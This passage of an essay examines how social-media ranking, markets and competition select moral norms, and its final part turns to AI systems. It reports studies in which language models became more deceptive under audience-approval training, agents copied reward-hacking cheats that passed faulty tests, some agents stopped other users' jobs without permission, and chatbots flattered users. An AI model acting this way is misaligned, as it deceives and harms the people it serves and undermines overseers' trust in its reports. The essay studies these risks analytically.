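The experiment shows that some political opinions depended on which feed people happened to get. That alone doesn't discredit them, because chance can also decide who picks up a good newspaper. It matters more that the ranked feed favoured posts with more likes, averaging 13,212 per post compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. Unless people react more to sound arguments than to unsound ones, the ranked feed would have promoted the same posts whichever side was right. The ranked feed also showed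 58 per cent fewer posts from news organisations, which gave readers fewer chances to notice a factual error.

### Selection without ranking

Users would still select ideas without the ranking, because they decide what to repost and whom to follow. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, simulated a platform with 500 users. A language model generated each user's actions from a profile based on a US election survey. By the end, roughly 92 per cent of the links connected users in the same political camp. The most popular tenth of users had at least three-quarters of the followers, and strong partisans had slightly more followers than moderates.

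Half of each user's timeline consisted of widely reposted posts from strangers, which is a simple kind of engagement ranking, so Larooij and Törnberg are not quite right that these patterns arose without a recommendation algorithm. Their chronological version, which showed strangers' posts in order of time, is a better test of that claim. In that version, the most popular user had 56 followers on average instead of 203, but the two camps stayed as separate as before, and the link between partisanship and influence grew stronger.

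This makes it harder to attribute the whole problem to ranking, and it fits the finding that false news spread faster than true news on Twitter when the feed was still mostly chronological. The evidence is weak, though, because a language model that knows a user's party may behave more stereotypically than a real person would. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) gives the method some support, because adding news to feeds in its simulation of 13,835 users had effects similar to those in a human study. But predicting who will engage with a news story is much easier than predicting how a whole network will develop.

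### Ranking by stated preference

A company chooses its ranking criterion, so it could choose a better one, such as what users say they want to see. Many platforms already survey users about individual posts and use the answers in ranking, but they collect far fewer survey responses than clicks, so engagement still dominates.

Milli and colleagues took the roughly twenty tweets each participant had judged and picked the ten the participant most wanted to see. The resulting timelines were less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, almost entirely because they had fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the participant's own side. Hostility towards the other side hardly changed. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets reduced hostility sharply without making the timelines more one-sided.

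People may have wanted to avoid those tweets because they were rude or uncomfortable to read. A slaveholder with full control over his feed could have removed every abolitionist from it. Stating a preference is closer to reflective endorsement than clicking is, because people have to stop and think before they answer. But wanting to see a post is different from judging it right, and participants in the study could reject a view without hearing from the people it affects.

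### Bridging-based ranking

Another option is bridging-based ranking, which rewards posts that appeal to people on opposing sides. Suppose 90 per cent of Democrats and 10 per cent of Republicans approve of one post, while 50 per cent of each party approve of another. A ranking that averages the two parties' approval rates gives both posts 50 per cent, but one that multiplies the rates gives the first post 0.09 and the second 0.25.

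*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) compared five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X among 9,386 people over six months around the 2024 US election. Taken together, the alternatives reduced hostility between parties by 0.027 SD, or about 1.5 degrees on the warmth scale. The Meta experiments could easily have missed an effect that small. The extension that changed the rankings worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw the usual feeds on their phones.

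Promoting posts that showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning had no significant effect on hostility by itself. The effect was significant when the ranking also demoted insults and outrage (0.042 SD). Adding news from reliable sources also had a significant effect (0.044 SD). The version closest to ranking by cross-party approval replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. It had no significant effect on hostility, though this may reflect the model's predictions more than real approval.

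A platform that sells advertising may resist any change that reduces use, though the reduction could be small. Piccardi and colleagues found no measurable loss of engagement, and the alternatives that Stray and colleagues tested reduced time on Facebook and Reddit but increased it on X. Participants reported slightly worse experiences overall, however. In the simulations in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), a chronological feed lowered retweets on average but raised them in about a third of months.

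Less hostility between parties is probably good, but it doesn't show that the posts people see are morally better, because a feed could make opponents friendlier by hiding the questions they most need to argue about.

Approval from both sides is nonetheless better evidence of merit than popularity with one. Suppose each party approves of 70 per cent of sound moral claims and 40 per cent of unsound ones. If a claim starts with even odds of being sound, approval from one party raises the odds to 7 to 4. Approval from both raises them to about 3 to 1, provided the parties' errors are independent. If they make the same errors, the second party's approval adds no evidence. A million likes from people who share one bias may therefore be weaker evidence than modest approval from both sides.

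Opposing parties often share errors, especially about people who belong to neither. The delegates who drafted the US Constitution in 1787 disagreed about slavery, but they agreed to protect the slave trade for twenty years, and no slave had a vote on it. Bridging can also hold back reforms that are right. An abolitionist pamphlet would have scored badly in the 1830s because slaveholders would have hated it, while a plea for both sides to calm down might have done well. Companies could reduce the problem of shared errors by counting the approval of the people a proposal affects, such as prisoners when the subject is prisons. That would not help animals or future generations, who cannot register approval.

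## Judging norms shaped by markets

Customers favor some ways of doing business over others, so a market selects norms of conduct as well as goods. A shopkeeper with honest scales may win customers from a rival who cheats, and other shopkeepers may then copy him. Writers have disagreed for about three centuries over whether this selection improves people's morals. In *Rival Interpretations of Market Society*, the economist Albert Hirschman (1982) traced the main theories and found that their supporters had almost entirely ignored one another.

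### Does commerce civilise or corrupt?

In the eighteenth century, the usual view was that commerce made people gentler and more honest. The most detailed explanation Hirschman could find came from Samuel Ricard's trade manual, first published in 1704. According to the manual, a merchant who wants to succeed learns to be honest, or at least to look respectable, because a scandal would damage his credit.

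Suppose a merchant earns 10 from each honest sale to a customer and 50 from cheating her, after which she never returns. If the chance that she comes back after an honest sale is p, honesty earns him 10/(1 − p) in the long run, which exceeds 50 only if p is above 0.8. Honesty is therefore more profitable for a merchant with regular customers, but not for one who sells to passing travellers, unless the travellers warn each other. A merchant who acts honestly for years may come to believe that dishonesty is wrong and teach his children the same.

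The opposing theory is that markets destroy the morals they depend on. Fred Hirsch, whose 1976 book Hirschman discusses, argued that trade needs truthfulness, trust and restraint, which people had learned from older sources such as religion. He argued that people lose these habits as they get used to pursuing their own advantage, and that the market cannot replace them.

Markets can also do harm without changing anyone's character, because exchange spreads responsibility. When a shirt is made from cotton picked by slaves, the planter, the shipper, the mill owner, the shopkeeper and the customer each contribute only part of the wrong. Each can say that someone else would have taken their place. The slaves are not party to any of these sales, so they cannot refuse them.

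Hirschman thought both theories were probably true at once, just as a business has both income and expenses. *Moral Views of Market Society*, a review by the sociologists Fourcade and Healy, found that these rival views survive in modern scholarship. One reason may be that they concern different norms. The merchant in the example loses money if he cheats his customer, but not if his cloth harms someone who never enters the shop. Hirschman's history fits this distinction. While Europeans praised the gentleness of commerce, their traders were causing havoc in Africa, Asia and America. He suggests that the praise faded when the Industrial Revolution brought similar havoc to Europe.

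### Prices as moral evidence

Prices reflect a lot of scattered knowledge, and they show what buyers will give up for something. But each buyer's wants affect prices in proportion to the buyer's money, so prices don't reliably show what matters.

Suppose 100 poor families want to keep a wood where they gather fuel, and each would give up a day's wage of $5 to save it. A rich man who wants the land for a hunting lodge bids $600, which he earns in less than an hour. The owner sells to him, although the families would together have given up 100 days of work. The owner can learn from the bids who will pay more, but not who needs the wood more or who has the better claim to it.

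Those who cannot pay have no influence on the price. A hen cannot bid for a larger cage, and people born in 2150 cannot bid for the oil that people burn today. The price of a slave reflected what buyers expected to earn from his work and left out what freedom was worth to him. Some slaves bought their freedom, but only with money their owners let them keep.

Prices can still carry some moral information. *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* (Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman) mentions research in which employers had to pay extra for morally questionable tasks, which is evidence that workers disliked them. But the research also found that workers sorted themselves between jobs. The questionable work therefore tends to go to the people who mind it least, so the extra pay may understate how much everyone else objects.

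### The price of a mouse

In 2013 the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech published an experiment that seemed to show that markets corrupt people. *Markets Make Us Less Moral* (Draxler 2013) reports that they offered 124 people a choice between €10 and the life of a healthy laboratory mouse, after showing them a video of how the mouse would die. Of those who decided alone, 46 per cent accepted its death for €10 or less.

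Another 72 people bargained in pairs. Each seller had a mouse, which died if he and the buyer agreed on how to split €20. This time 72 per cent of sellers accepted €10 or less. In a larger market with seven buyers and nine sellers, 76 per cent did. When the researchers replaced the mouse with a coupon, people behaved much the same in the market as they did alone, so bargaining seemed to weaken moral concern in particular. Falk and Szech suggested that traders shared the guilt, followed other traders' example, or were too busy bargaining to think about the mouse.

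However, the people who decided alone did so once, while the traders played ten rounds. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, separated the effects of trading and repetition. Their participants in Zurich could take up to 20 Swiss francs, but if they did, the researchers withheld a donation of 60 francs for a leprosy patient's surgery. Some bargained over the 20 francs and others decided alone, in either one round or ten. The table gives the share who accepted 10 francs or less at least once.

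| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Bargaining in a market | 41.8% | 74.5% |

Comparing the top left figure with the bottom right reproduces Falk and Szech's result. But when the number of rounds was the same, the market made no statistically significant difference. Repetition accounted for most of the gap, partly because anyone who gave in once in ten rounds counted as having given in. When Bartling and colleagues used each person's median choice instead, the ten-round figures were 57.1 per cent for people deciding alone and 56.6 per cent for people in the market. The researchers suggest that people who had done the right thing in one round felt entitled to take the money in another.

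This removes most of the mouse experiment's support for the corruption theory, but it doesn't refute the theory. With about 100 people in each group, the one-round comparison could not have ruled out a difference of 10 percentage points in either direction. Bartling and colleagues say only that less is known about markets and morals than people had thought.

### When someone else will sell

In both experiments, a trader who refused to deal could save the mouse or the donation, but in most real markets a customer who is refused goes to another seller. Ziegler and colleagues tested whether this difference matters by running markets in which each trade cancelled a donation to UNICEF for measles vaccines. They also had people decide alone as many times as others traded, so repetition could not explain the results.

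When each person could trade only one unit, 16 per cent tried to make trades that earned them almost nothing and did comparatively large harm. Allowing three units each raised this to 32 per cent. When any trader could supply the whole market, so that nobody's refusal could prevent a trade, it rose to 83 per cent. Total volume was what one would expect from people who did not care about the vaccines at all.

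When Ziegler and colleagues put people with average moral concern together, moral restraint collapsed just as completely, so a few ruthless traders probably did not cause the collapse. Beliefs about the other traders mattered more, since people traded more when the researchers led them to expect more trading by others.

The participants had not changed their minds about what was right. They rated trading as about equally inappropriate in all the markets, and only slightly less inappropriate than in individual decisions. This matters when inferring moral views from what people buy and sell. A large trade in a harmful product may mean that people approve of it, or that each of them disapproves but thinks abstaining would achieve nothing.

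### Forty-five experiments on competition

The results of such experiments depend heavily on details, as the dispute over the mice shows. To measure how heavily, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, asked research teams to design an online experiment on whether competition affects moral behaviour, then ran 45 randomly selected designs on 18,123 people. In one, participants reported how many puzzles they had solved and could earn a bonus for reporting more than a rival. In another, participants competed for a £10 prize and then decided how much of a separate 50 pence to give to charity.

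On average, competition made behaviour worse by 0.086 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.027 to 0.144). This is a very small effect. A randomly chosen competitor would have behaved worse than a randomly chosen non-competitor about 52 times in 100.

The standard deviation of the true effect across designs was 0.169, much larger than the size of the average effect. If the effects follow a normal curve, competition would improve behaviour in about three designs out of ten. A researcher who picked one of these designs at random could expect anything from a worsening of 0.48 SD to an improvement of 0.31 SD. Recruiting more people would not narrow this range much, because most of it comes from the choice of design. Huber and colleagues conclude that a single design provides little evidence about the general question. This limitation also applies to the mouse and vaccine studies.

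The average effect is also less certain than the variation across designs. The half of the designs that other teams rated higher for quality showed no clear evidence of any effect. Most of the designs were contests rather than markets, and the participants competed online against strangers for small sums, in a very different position from a baker who has sold bread on the same street for twenty years.

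### Fairness to strangers

Field studies look at people who have lived with markets for years. *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (Henrich et al., 2010) reports experiments with 2,148 people in 15 populations, from Hadza foragers in Tanzania to wage earners in Missouri. In the simplest experiment, one person received a day's wage and decided how much of it to give to an anonymous member of the community. The researchers measured exposure to markets by the share of calories that households bought rather than grew, hunted or fished.

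Across the 15 populations, average gifts ranged from 26 to 47 per cent of the money, and people gave more where they bought more of their food (the correlation was 0.72). After adjusting for income, education, religion and other factors, the expected gift was about 17 percentage points higher in a population that bought all its food than in one that bought none. Two populations in New Guinea were exceptions, giving a good deal although they bought little of their food.

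Henrich and colleagues think that cash and anonymity prompt people to apply whatever norms they have for dealing with strangers. Someone who shares meat with everyone in camp may have no norm of giving money to a person she cannot identify, so these results do not show that foragers are selfish.

Enke (2023), in *Market exposure and human morality*, looked for the same pattern in the folklore of 943 pre-industrial societies. He built a market index by counting the concepts related to trade and money in each society's stories, and measured how often the stories involved universal values such as justice and tolerance, relative to group values such as family and obedience. A society one standard deviation higher on the market index was 0.40 standard deviations higher on universal values. The relationship held when he compared only societies within 100 kilometres of each other. But these counts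 don't reflect how a story portrays the concepts, so a tale about a merchant who cheats a widow raises the market index as much as one about an honest merchant.

### Which causes which?

The causation behind all these correlations could run the other way. People who already treat strangers fairly make better trading partners, so markets may grow where fairness is common. Something else may also cause both fairness and market growth. In an article for the IMF (2025), Enke notes that societies with looser kinship networks tend to hold more universal values. People in such societies may also trade more with strangers because they have fewer relatives to rely on.

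Enke tries to isolate the effect of markets on morals by using conditions that encourage trade but that morals could not have created. If one valley produces salt and the next produces grain, their inhabitants have a reason to trade whatever they think about strangers. He uses this kind of ecological diversity, and distance from historical trade routes, and finds tentative evidence that markets affect morals. Distance from trade routes is a weaker test than it looks, because preachers and armies also travelled those routes and may have changed morals themselves. Enke thinks that markets and morals shaped each other.

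Comparing people within the same village rules out some of the other explanations. In experiments with 543 people in 13 Greenlandic villages, people who took part in the market behaved more morally towards anonymous others than people who did not. Market participants also treated strangers and fellow villagers alike, while non-participants favoured fellow villagers. These differences may still arise because people who are comfortable with strangers choose market work.

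Random assignment avoids that problem. In *Markets and Morality*, Chen and Reinhart assigned workers in several countries to different market conditions. In low-income countries, paying workers through a contest made them more inclined to believe that some acts, particularly those towards outsiders, are wrong whatever the consequences. Productive workers gave more to charity and unproductive ones gave less. The experiment shows that market conditions can change moral views, but the same market may affect winners and losers differently.

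It seems likely, then, that markets have some effect on how people treat strangers. This supports the civilising theory, but it also supports a debunking argument. In a review of research on universal values, Enke describes an emerging consensus that groups differ partly because their morals support cooperation in economic production. If people came to believe in fairness to strangers because it was good for business, they might have believed it whether or not it was true. Trade might also explain belief in the moral equality of persons, which Huemer argued we wouldn't expect from genes or group loyalty.

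The debunking argument is less damaging if moral truth concerns what makes lives go well. Trade that both sides enter freely and honestly usually benefits both, so norms that make such trade possible tend to improve the traders' lives. This is a reason to expect markets to favour some good norms, but it applies only to norms about people with something to trade.

### Haskell's thesis and the slave trade

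The historian Thomas Haskell argued in *Capitalism and the Origins of the Humanitarian Sensibility* (1985) that markets could extend people's concern even to those who had nothing to trade. In his view, people feel responsible for strangers' suffering only if they think it right to help strangers, see a connection between their own conduct and the suffering, and know of some ordinary, workable way to relieve it.

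Haskell thought long-distance trade taught people to see how their actions affected distant strangers. A merchant who signs a contract in Bristol for delivery in Jamaica has to keep promises to people he'll never meet and foresee what his decisions will cause months later. Once people were used to thinking like this, they could see that buying sugar helped keep slaves in the cane fields, and that they could do something about it. The prominence of Quaker merchants among early opponents of slavery fits the theory.

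Haskell was responding to the historian David Brion Davis, who had argued that antislavery also served the interests of a rising capitalist class, though its supporters did not intend this. On Davis's account, directing moral outrage at slavery made harsh conditions for wage labourers at home look acceptable by comparison. The disagreement affects how far to trust the abolitionists' belief. Davis's account implies that the belief spread partly because it was useful to employers. Haskell instead thought that markets helped people notice a fact about the consequences of their own actions, and Street's dilemma does not apply to factual beliefs.

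But markets also drove the slave trade. Historians estimate that traders forced about 12.5 million Africans onto ships crossing the Atlantic. Those traders had all the skills Haskell described. They raised credit, kept contracts and planned voyages that lasted more than a year. In 1781 the crew of the British ship *Zong* threw more than 130 captives into the sea, and the ship's owners then filed an insurance claim for them.

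Haskell could reply that he described only what made humanitarian reform possible, and never claimed that everyone who traded would become a reformer. That is fair, but it makes the theory hard to test, since a merchant who joined the abolitionists and one who bought slaves are both consistent with it. The Dutch are harder to explain, because they built perhaps the most commercial society of the seventeenth century but never produced an antislavery movement on the British scale.

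Markets may have helped to produce the norm against slavery, but because they select for profit, they worked against that norm as long as slavery was profitable. Britain's slave trade ended in 1807 because a public campaign had persuaded Parliament to ban it.

### Sandel against Storr and Choi

The modern version of the corruption theory is less about trade in general than about pricing particular things. The philosopher Michael Sandel, in *What Money Can't Buy* (2012), makes two objections to this. A poor person who sells a kidney, for example, may not be choosing freely, and a price can change what people think they are doing. Sandel cites a study of Israeli day-care centres that began to fine parents for collecting their children late. More parents came late, apparently because they now saw lateness as a service they could buy. He also describes a survey in a Swiss village that the government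 was considering as a site for nuclear waste. In the survey, 51 per cent of residents said they would accept the waste, but only 25 per cent did when researchers added an offer of yearly payments.

In *Do Markets Corrupt Our Morals?* (2019), the economists Virgil Storr and Ginny Choi argue that markets do not. They find that people in societies that rely more on markets are richer and healthier, trust each other more, and put up with less corruption than people in societies that rely on them less. Their explanation, which resembles Ricard's, is that markets let people discover who is trustworthy and reward those who are.

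*Markets make us better people*, a blog post from the pro-market Adam Smith Institute, complains that critics such as Sandel rely mostly on thought experiments and anecdotes for questions that researchers could test. That complaint doesn't apply to the day-care study, which was a field experiment. Storr and Choi also have a problem with evidence, because market societies tend to have better courts and schools as well, and trust may have come before the markets.

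The two books disagree less than their titles suggest. A society could become more honest through trade and still damage a particular practice by putting a price on it. Storr and Choi's evidence is more relevant to whether commerce makes people treat strangers badly, and the field studies mostly support their view. Sandel's examples would be more useful to a day-care centre considering fines. Neither book gives much reason to think that a norm is right because a market sustains it.

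### Who can take their business elsewhere?

When judging a norm in a commercial society, it is useful to ask whether the people it protects can take their business elsewhere. If they can, others have a commercial reason to follow it. Examples include honest weights, punctuality, keeping contracts, and courtesy to customers of another religion. When such norms are widespread, they probably spread partly because they serve both buyers and sellers well.

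The market gives much less support to norms that protect outsiders. Customers sometimes pay to protect them, as when they buy eggs from hens that live outdoors, but the hens' treatment then depends on how many shoppers care about them and how much those shoppers can afford to spend. In an experiment that Ziegler and colleagues describe, fair and unfair products could coexist, though Swiss consumers chose the fair one about 14 percentage points less often in a market than when they decided alone.

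Even paying customers can lose this protection if other customers dislike them. A restaurant owner in the segregated American South might gain less money from serving black customers than he lost from white customers who left. Competition would then reward him for turning black customers away, whatever he thought of segregation.

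## Judging values shaped by competition among AI systems

The owner of a segregated restaurant could turn black customers away because he needed white customers more. Most people today have more leverage than those black customers had, because firms want their labour and money and governments want their taxes. But AI systems may come to supply much of that labour, and competition might then reward values that are worse for people than the ones it rewards now. Writers disagree about how likely that is.

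### Two early arguments

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) attacked what he called the Panglossian view, that evolution will probably continue to go well because it has gone well so far. He imagined a time when people can copy their minds into computers. A copied mind that needs to do its accounts, or even make decisions about its personal life, can hire a specialised program. Minds that insist on doing everything themselves lose ground to those that don't. In the end there may be great wealth and no conscious being left to enjoy it. In a milder version, the workers are still conscious but do nothing except drudgery, because humour, art and friendship no longer help them compete.

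One might reply that seemingly useless behaviour has often had evolutionary benefits. A peacock's tail attracts mates because only a healthy bird can carry such a burden, and some human art and play may also have begun as display. Bostrom answers that future minds could prove their qualities more efficiently, much as a lender now checks a borrower's bank statements instead of judging by their watch. He adds that some displays have no value in themselves, such as the contests in which Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest destroyed their own wealth.

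A group can lose a competition without dying out. Suppose people who keep their hobbies own half the world's wealth and increase it by 2 per cent a year, while everyone else increases theirs by 3 per cent. After 500 years the hobbyists are about 20,000 times richer than they were, but they own less than 1 per cent of everything. They might still live well if the owners of the other 99 per cent left them alone, but Bostrom doubts that would last. He claimed only that the past gives us little reason to rule this out, not that it will happen.

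Bostrom's story needs technology that nobody has. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) makes a related argument about AI systems that companies and armies would want to buy. The biologist Richard Lewontin listed three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds leave more copies than others. AI systems meet all three, because developers build different systems, base new ones on old ones, and copy whatever succeeds. Hendrycks expects the winners to be selfish, meaning that they spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. For example, a company that forbids its system to break the law may lose to a rival that only tells its system to avoid getting caught.

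Lewontin's conditions imply that selection will happen, but not what it will favour. They don't determine whether the covariance between worth and copying in the Price equation is positive or negative. In one of Hendrycks's examples, the web browser Internet Explorer died out because it was slow, unreliable and insecure. Selection gave users roughly what they wanted in that case. His conclusion therefore depends on his claims about what buyers will reward, and the example of the law-breaking company is more persuasive than the three conditions.

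### Institutions that need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) raise a similar worry in *Gradual Disempowerment* without assuming that any AI system is selfish. They argue that the economy, the state and culture have served people partly because none of them could work without people.

In the United States, household spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and labour has received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century. Firms make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because firms need their work. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can all refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues point to states funded by oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and tend to listen to them less. If AI systems did the work and policed the streets, and taxes on their owners' profits funded the government,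 people could still vote and boycott, but institutions would lose less by ignoring them.

The history of slavery suggests that people are protected by being able to refuse something others need, rather than by being needed alone. Planters needed their slaves' labour more than most employers need anyone's, but could treat them terribly because the slaves could not withhold it. But a state can go on serving citizens even when it needs their taxes less than before. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, and it has remained one.

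Kulveit and colleagues would answer that such protections are hard to maintain, because losing influence in one area makes it easier to lose influence in another. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape laws and public attitudes. Remedies can have the same problem. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, it rescues people from poverty but makes them dependent on a government that no longer needs their work or taxes.

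### How culture could turn against its hosts

The cultural part of the argument bears most directly on moral beliefs. It has five steps:

1. A belief or practice survives only if people learn it and pass it on.
2. Ideas that help their holders often spread for that reason. Harmful ideas spread too, but a community that an idea ruins cannot go on spreading it, which limits the harm.
3. AI systems begin to write, choose and pass on stories, news and advice, and some become people's friends or partners. An idea's success then depends partly on how easily AI systems can handle it.
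4. AI systems can produce and test many versions of an idea at once, so people have less time to recognise a dangerous one and learn to resist it.
5. If an idea can spread among AI systems alone, it can survive the ruin of the people who hold it, and the old limit on harm disappears.

That limit was never very tight. Chinese communities, for example, survived centuries of footbinding. Losing the limit would therefore remove a protection against ruin, but it already gave little protection against ordinary injustice. The third and fourth steps are closer to what people can observe now, since ranking programs already help decide which posts people see.

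Kulveit and colleagues describe an early example, a personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. It called itself Sydney and was moody and sometimes hostile. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and those texts entered the training data for later models. Models from other companies now fall into similar behaviour after a few lines of prompting. This suggests that Sydney's personality spread through training data, but those models may also have learned the behaviour from older fiction about unstable computers. The harm was small, and companies now adjust their products to prevent it.

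Sahoo (2026) argues in *Memetic Capture* that cultural change is more dangerous than economic change because it is harder to notice. People notice when they lose their jobs, but if their values shift, they judge the shift by their new values. He proposes that assemblies of randomly chosen citizens should set binding standards for whole classes of cultural AI before anyone releases them. But good changes are hard to notice for the same reason. Most people raised after abolition approve of it, and a population with captured values would approve of those values too. An assembly would do better to look for signs that depend less on its members' own values, such as whether a new moral view rests on false beliefs and what the people it affects say about it.

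### Moloch's Bargain

If these arguments are right, competition for approval will make AI systems worse. El and Zou (2025) tested this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news stories.

For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two messages. Another language model, playing 20 different people, picked the message each would prefer. El and Zou then trained the first model on the message the majority chose. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. They tested the models on 1,024 new items in each setting and used another language model to look for deception and other harms. The table gives the results for the version with comments.

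| Setting and model | Wins against the untrained model | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

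Deception rose in five of the six cases, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Populist rhetoric in the election messages rose from 26.7 to 29.9 per cent for Qwen and from 23.0 to 25.0 per cent for Llama. The share of social media posts that encouraged harmful behaviour also rose.

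El and Zou stress relative changes, such as a 189 per cent rise in disinformation for Qwen on social media. The absolute rates are less alarming, since more than 95 per cent of Qwen's posts still passed the check. Llama's posts became both more truthful and more popular, so competition does not always favour deception. In sales, Qwen became more deceptive but hardly more persuasive, which suggests some of the change may be a side effect of training rather than a reason for success. Both models are far weaker than today's leading ones.

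Still, this is the nearest thing to a direct test of selection, because audience approval determined which messages shaped the next version of the model. Real people also seem to share some of the simulated audience's tastes, since they chose the trained Llama model's sales pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56 per cent).

The audience saw only the messages, so it could not check them against the facts, and nobody returned a product that didn't match its description, such as a watch case that wasn't silicone. Like a merchant who sells to passing travellers, the models had no regular customers to lose.

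### Cheating that spreads between agents

Developers increasingly use AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, in teams whose members read one another's work. Bad conduct could spread within these teams by imitation, without anyone training a new model. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents.

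Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct solution failed. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. A cheating agent wrote code that produced the wrong answer the test expected, although the instructions forbade this. Seven per cent of agents working alone cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94 per cent of agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

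Vaid then varied the label and left the cheat unchanged. When the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw them cheated anyway. The label therefore mattered a great deal, but it was not the only cause. The cheat also showed agents how to pass a test that no honest solution could pass.

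In networks of 256 agents, Vaid planted one cheater and let each agent see the work of six neighbours, with no labels. The share of agents who cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three further rounds. It was 44 per cent among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2 per cent among the rest.

In these experiments, the cheat spread by imitation. The models never changed, and no agent produced more copies of itself by cheating. The "accepted" label served as a badly set criterion for selecting which practices spread. Agreement among many agents may therefore be very weak evidence that a practice is acceptable, because they may all have copied the same cheat.

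Cheating did not always spread, however. When honest agents in the networks posted warnings, cheating reached 12 per cent instead of 30. On a second problem in the same networks, no agent cheated. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated in any condition, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. How developers train a model may therefore matter more than the behaviour of the agents around it, though Vaid tested only one model from Claude's developer and only programming tasks.

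### One agent for each user

A group can also do badly even when each agent behaves reasonably. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams in which each user had a separate agent with a single agent that served everyone, using 77 scenarios in four settings: researchers sharing a computing budget, programmers sharing a queue for code changes, patients sharing a clinic's calendar, and friends sharing an order or a booking.

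Teams did worse than single agents in all four cases. With the computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30 per cent of the best possible result, while a single agent achieved 64 per cent. In the shared orders and bookings, the single agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams.

Rivalry explains only part of this. As the computing teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. In the shared orders, agents often paid before reading a message about what someone wanted. Blocking payment until an agent had read its messages fixed 73 per cent of the failed Opus 5 cases. In the clinic, better instructions raised the teams' success rate from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, above the single agent's 84.3 per cent.

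Nothing in these scenarios reproduced or spread, so they don't show selection or imitation, but they offer some evidence about what selection might favour. Some GPT and Qwen agents often stopped or shrank other users' computing jobs without permission, and runs with this interference usually had higher total scores. Buyers who chose agents by total output might therefore favour ones that override other people, while buyers who looked only at their own results would have no reason to care about the group.

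### Selection for usefulness

Unlike wild animals, AI systems survive only if people decide to keep them, which the discussion so far leaves out. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, bases the case against Hendrycks on this difference. Organisms must keep themselves alive, and those that failed to compete for food and mates left no descendants, so natural selection gave animals drives for self-preservation and dominance. But staff at a data centre keep an AI system running, its goals come from users' requests, and developers adjust it until people like its answers. Technologies survive by being useful, so on this view selection should make AI systems submissive.

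Selection acts on dogs, which vary, inherit traits and leave different numbers of offspring, yet breeders have made most of them friendly. This is a good reply to the idea that selection alone will make AI systems selfish. But an agent can do harm without a drive to survive. Paliskara and colleagues mention a swarm of agents that hijacked a public wiki while trying to solve a security task. Hendrycks would add that a system that is hard to switch off will tend to outlast one that is easy to switch off, whatever its makers intended.

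Heylighen's argument has less force against Kulveit and colleagues, because their scenario does not require AI systems to disobey. Firms would replace workers with AI systems because the systems were useful and obedient. Obedience also helps only the person giving the orders, so a perfectly obedient system would have kept accounts for a slave trader.

Pleasing users is also different from serving them. Heylighen himself says that selection for usefulness produces flattery, and that chatbots have encouraged some users' delusions, sometimes leading to suicide. Hendrycks had explained that this happens because people who try to reward a system for being right can only reward it for saying what they already think is right.

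Suppose two AI advisers compete for the same users. One is candid and loses 5 per cent of its users each month because they dislike what they hear. The other flatters its users and loses 2 per cent a month. If everyone who leaves one adviser goes to the other, the flatterer ends up with about 71 per cent of the market, even if every user would prefer candour on reflection. If 10 per cent of the flatterer's users left each month because they discovered serious mistakes, the candid adviser would end up with two-thirds of the market.

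Selection by users should therefore work fairly well for tax advice, where a mistake brings a fine, but badly for moral advice. Someone whose adviser assures him that he owes his elderly father nothing may never learn that he was wrong, and his father, who is not a customer, has no influence over which advisers users select. If a moral opinion grew popular because people enjoyed hearing it from a chatbot, its popularity is little reason to trust it more.

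### Speed, competition and law

The case for worrying rests on three premises, the most secure of which is that AI systems can vary and spread quickly. Hendrycks points out that evolution depends on the number of generations, and that many generations of AI could pass in the time a human takes to grow up. In the earlier example, the easily taught bad norm displaced most of the good one in ten rounds. That would take 250 years if each round lasted 25 years, but ten days if each lasted a day.

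Speed also helps people correct errors. Ending footbinding meant persuading millions of families, whereas a company can change every copy of a model at once, as companies did to suppress Sydney. But someone has to notice the error and want to fix it, and a company that profits when its model flatters users may do neither.

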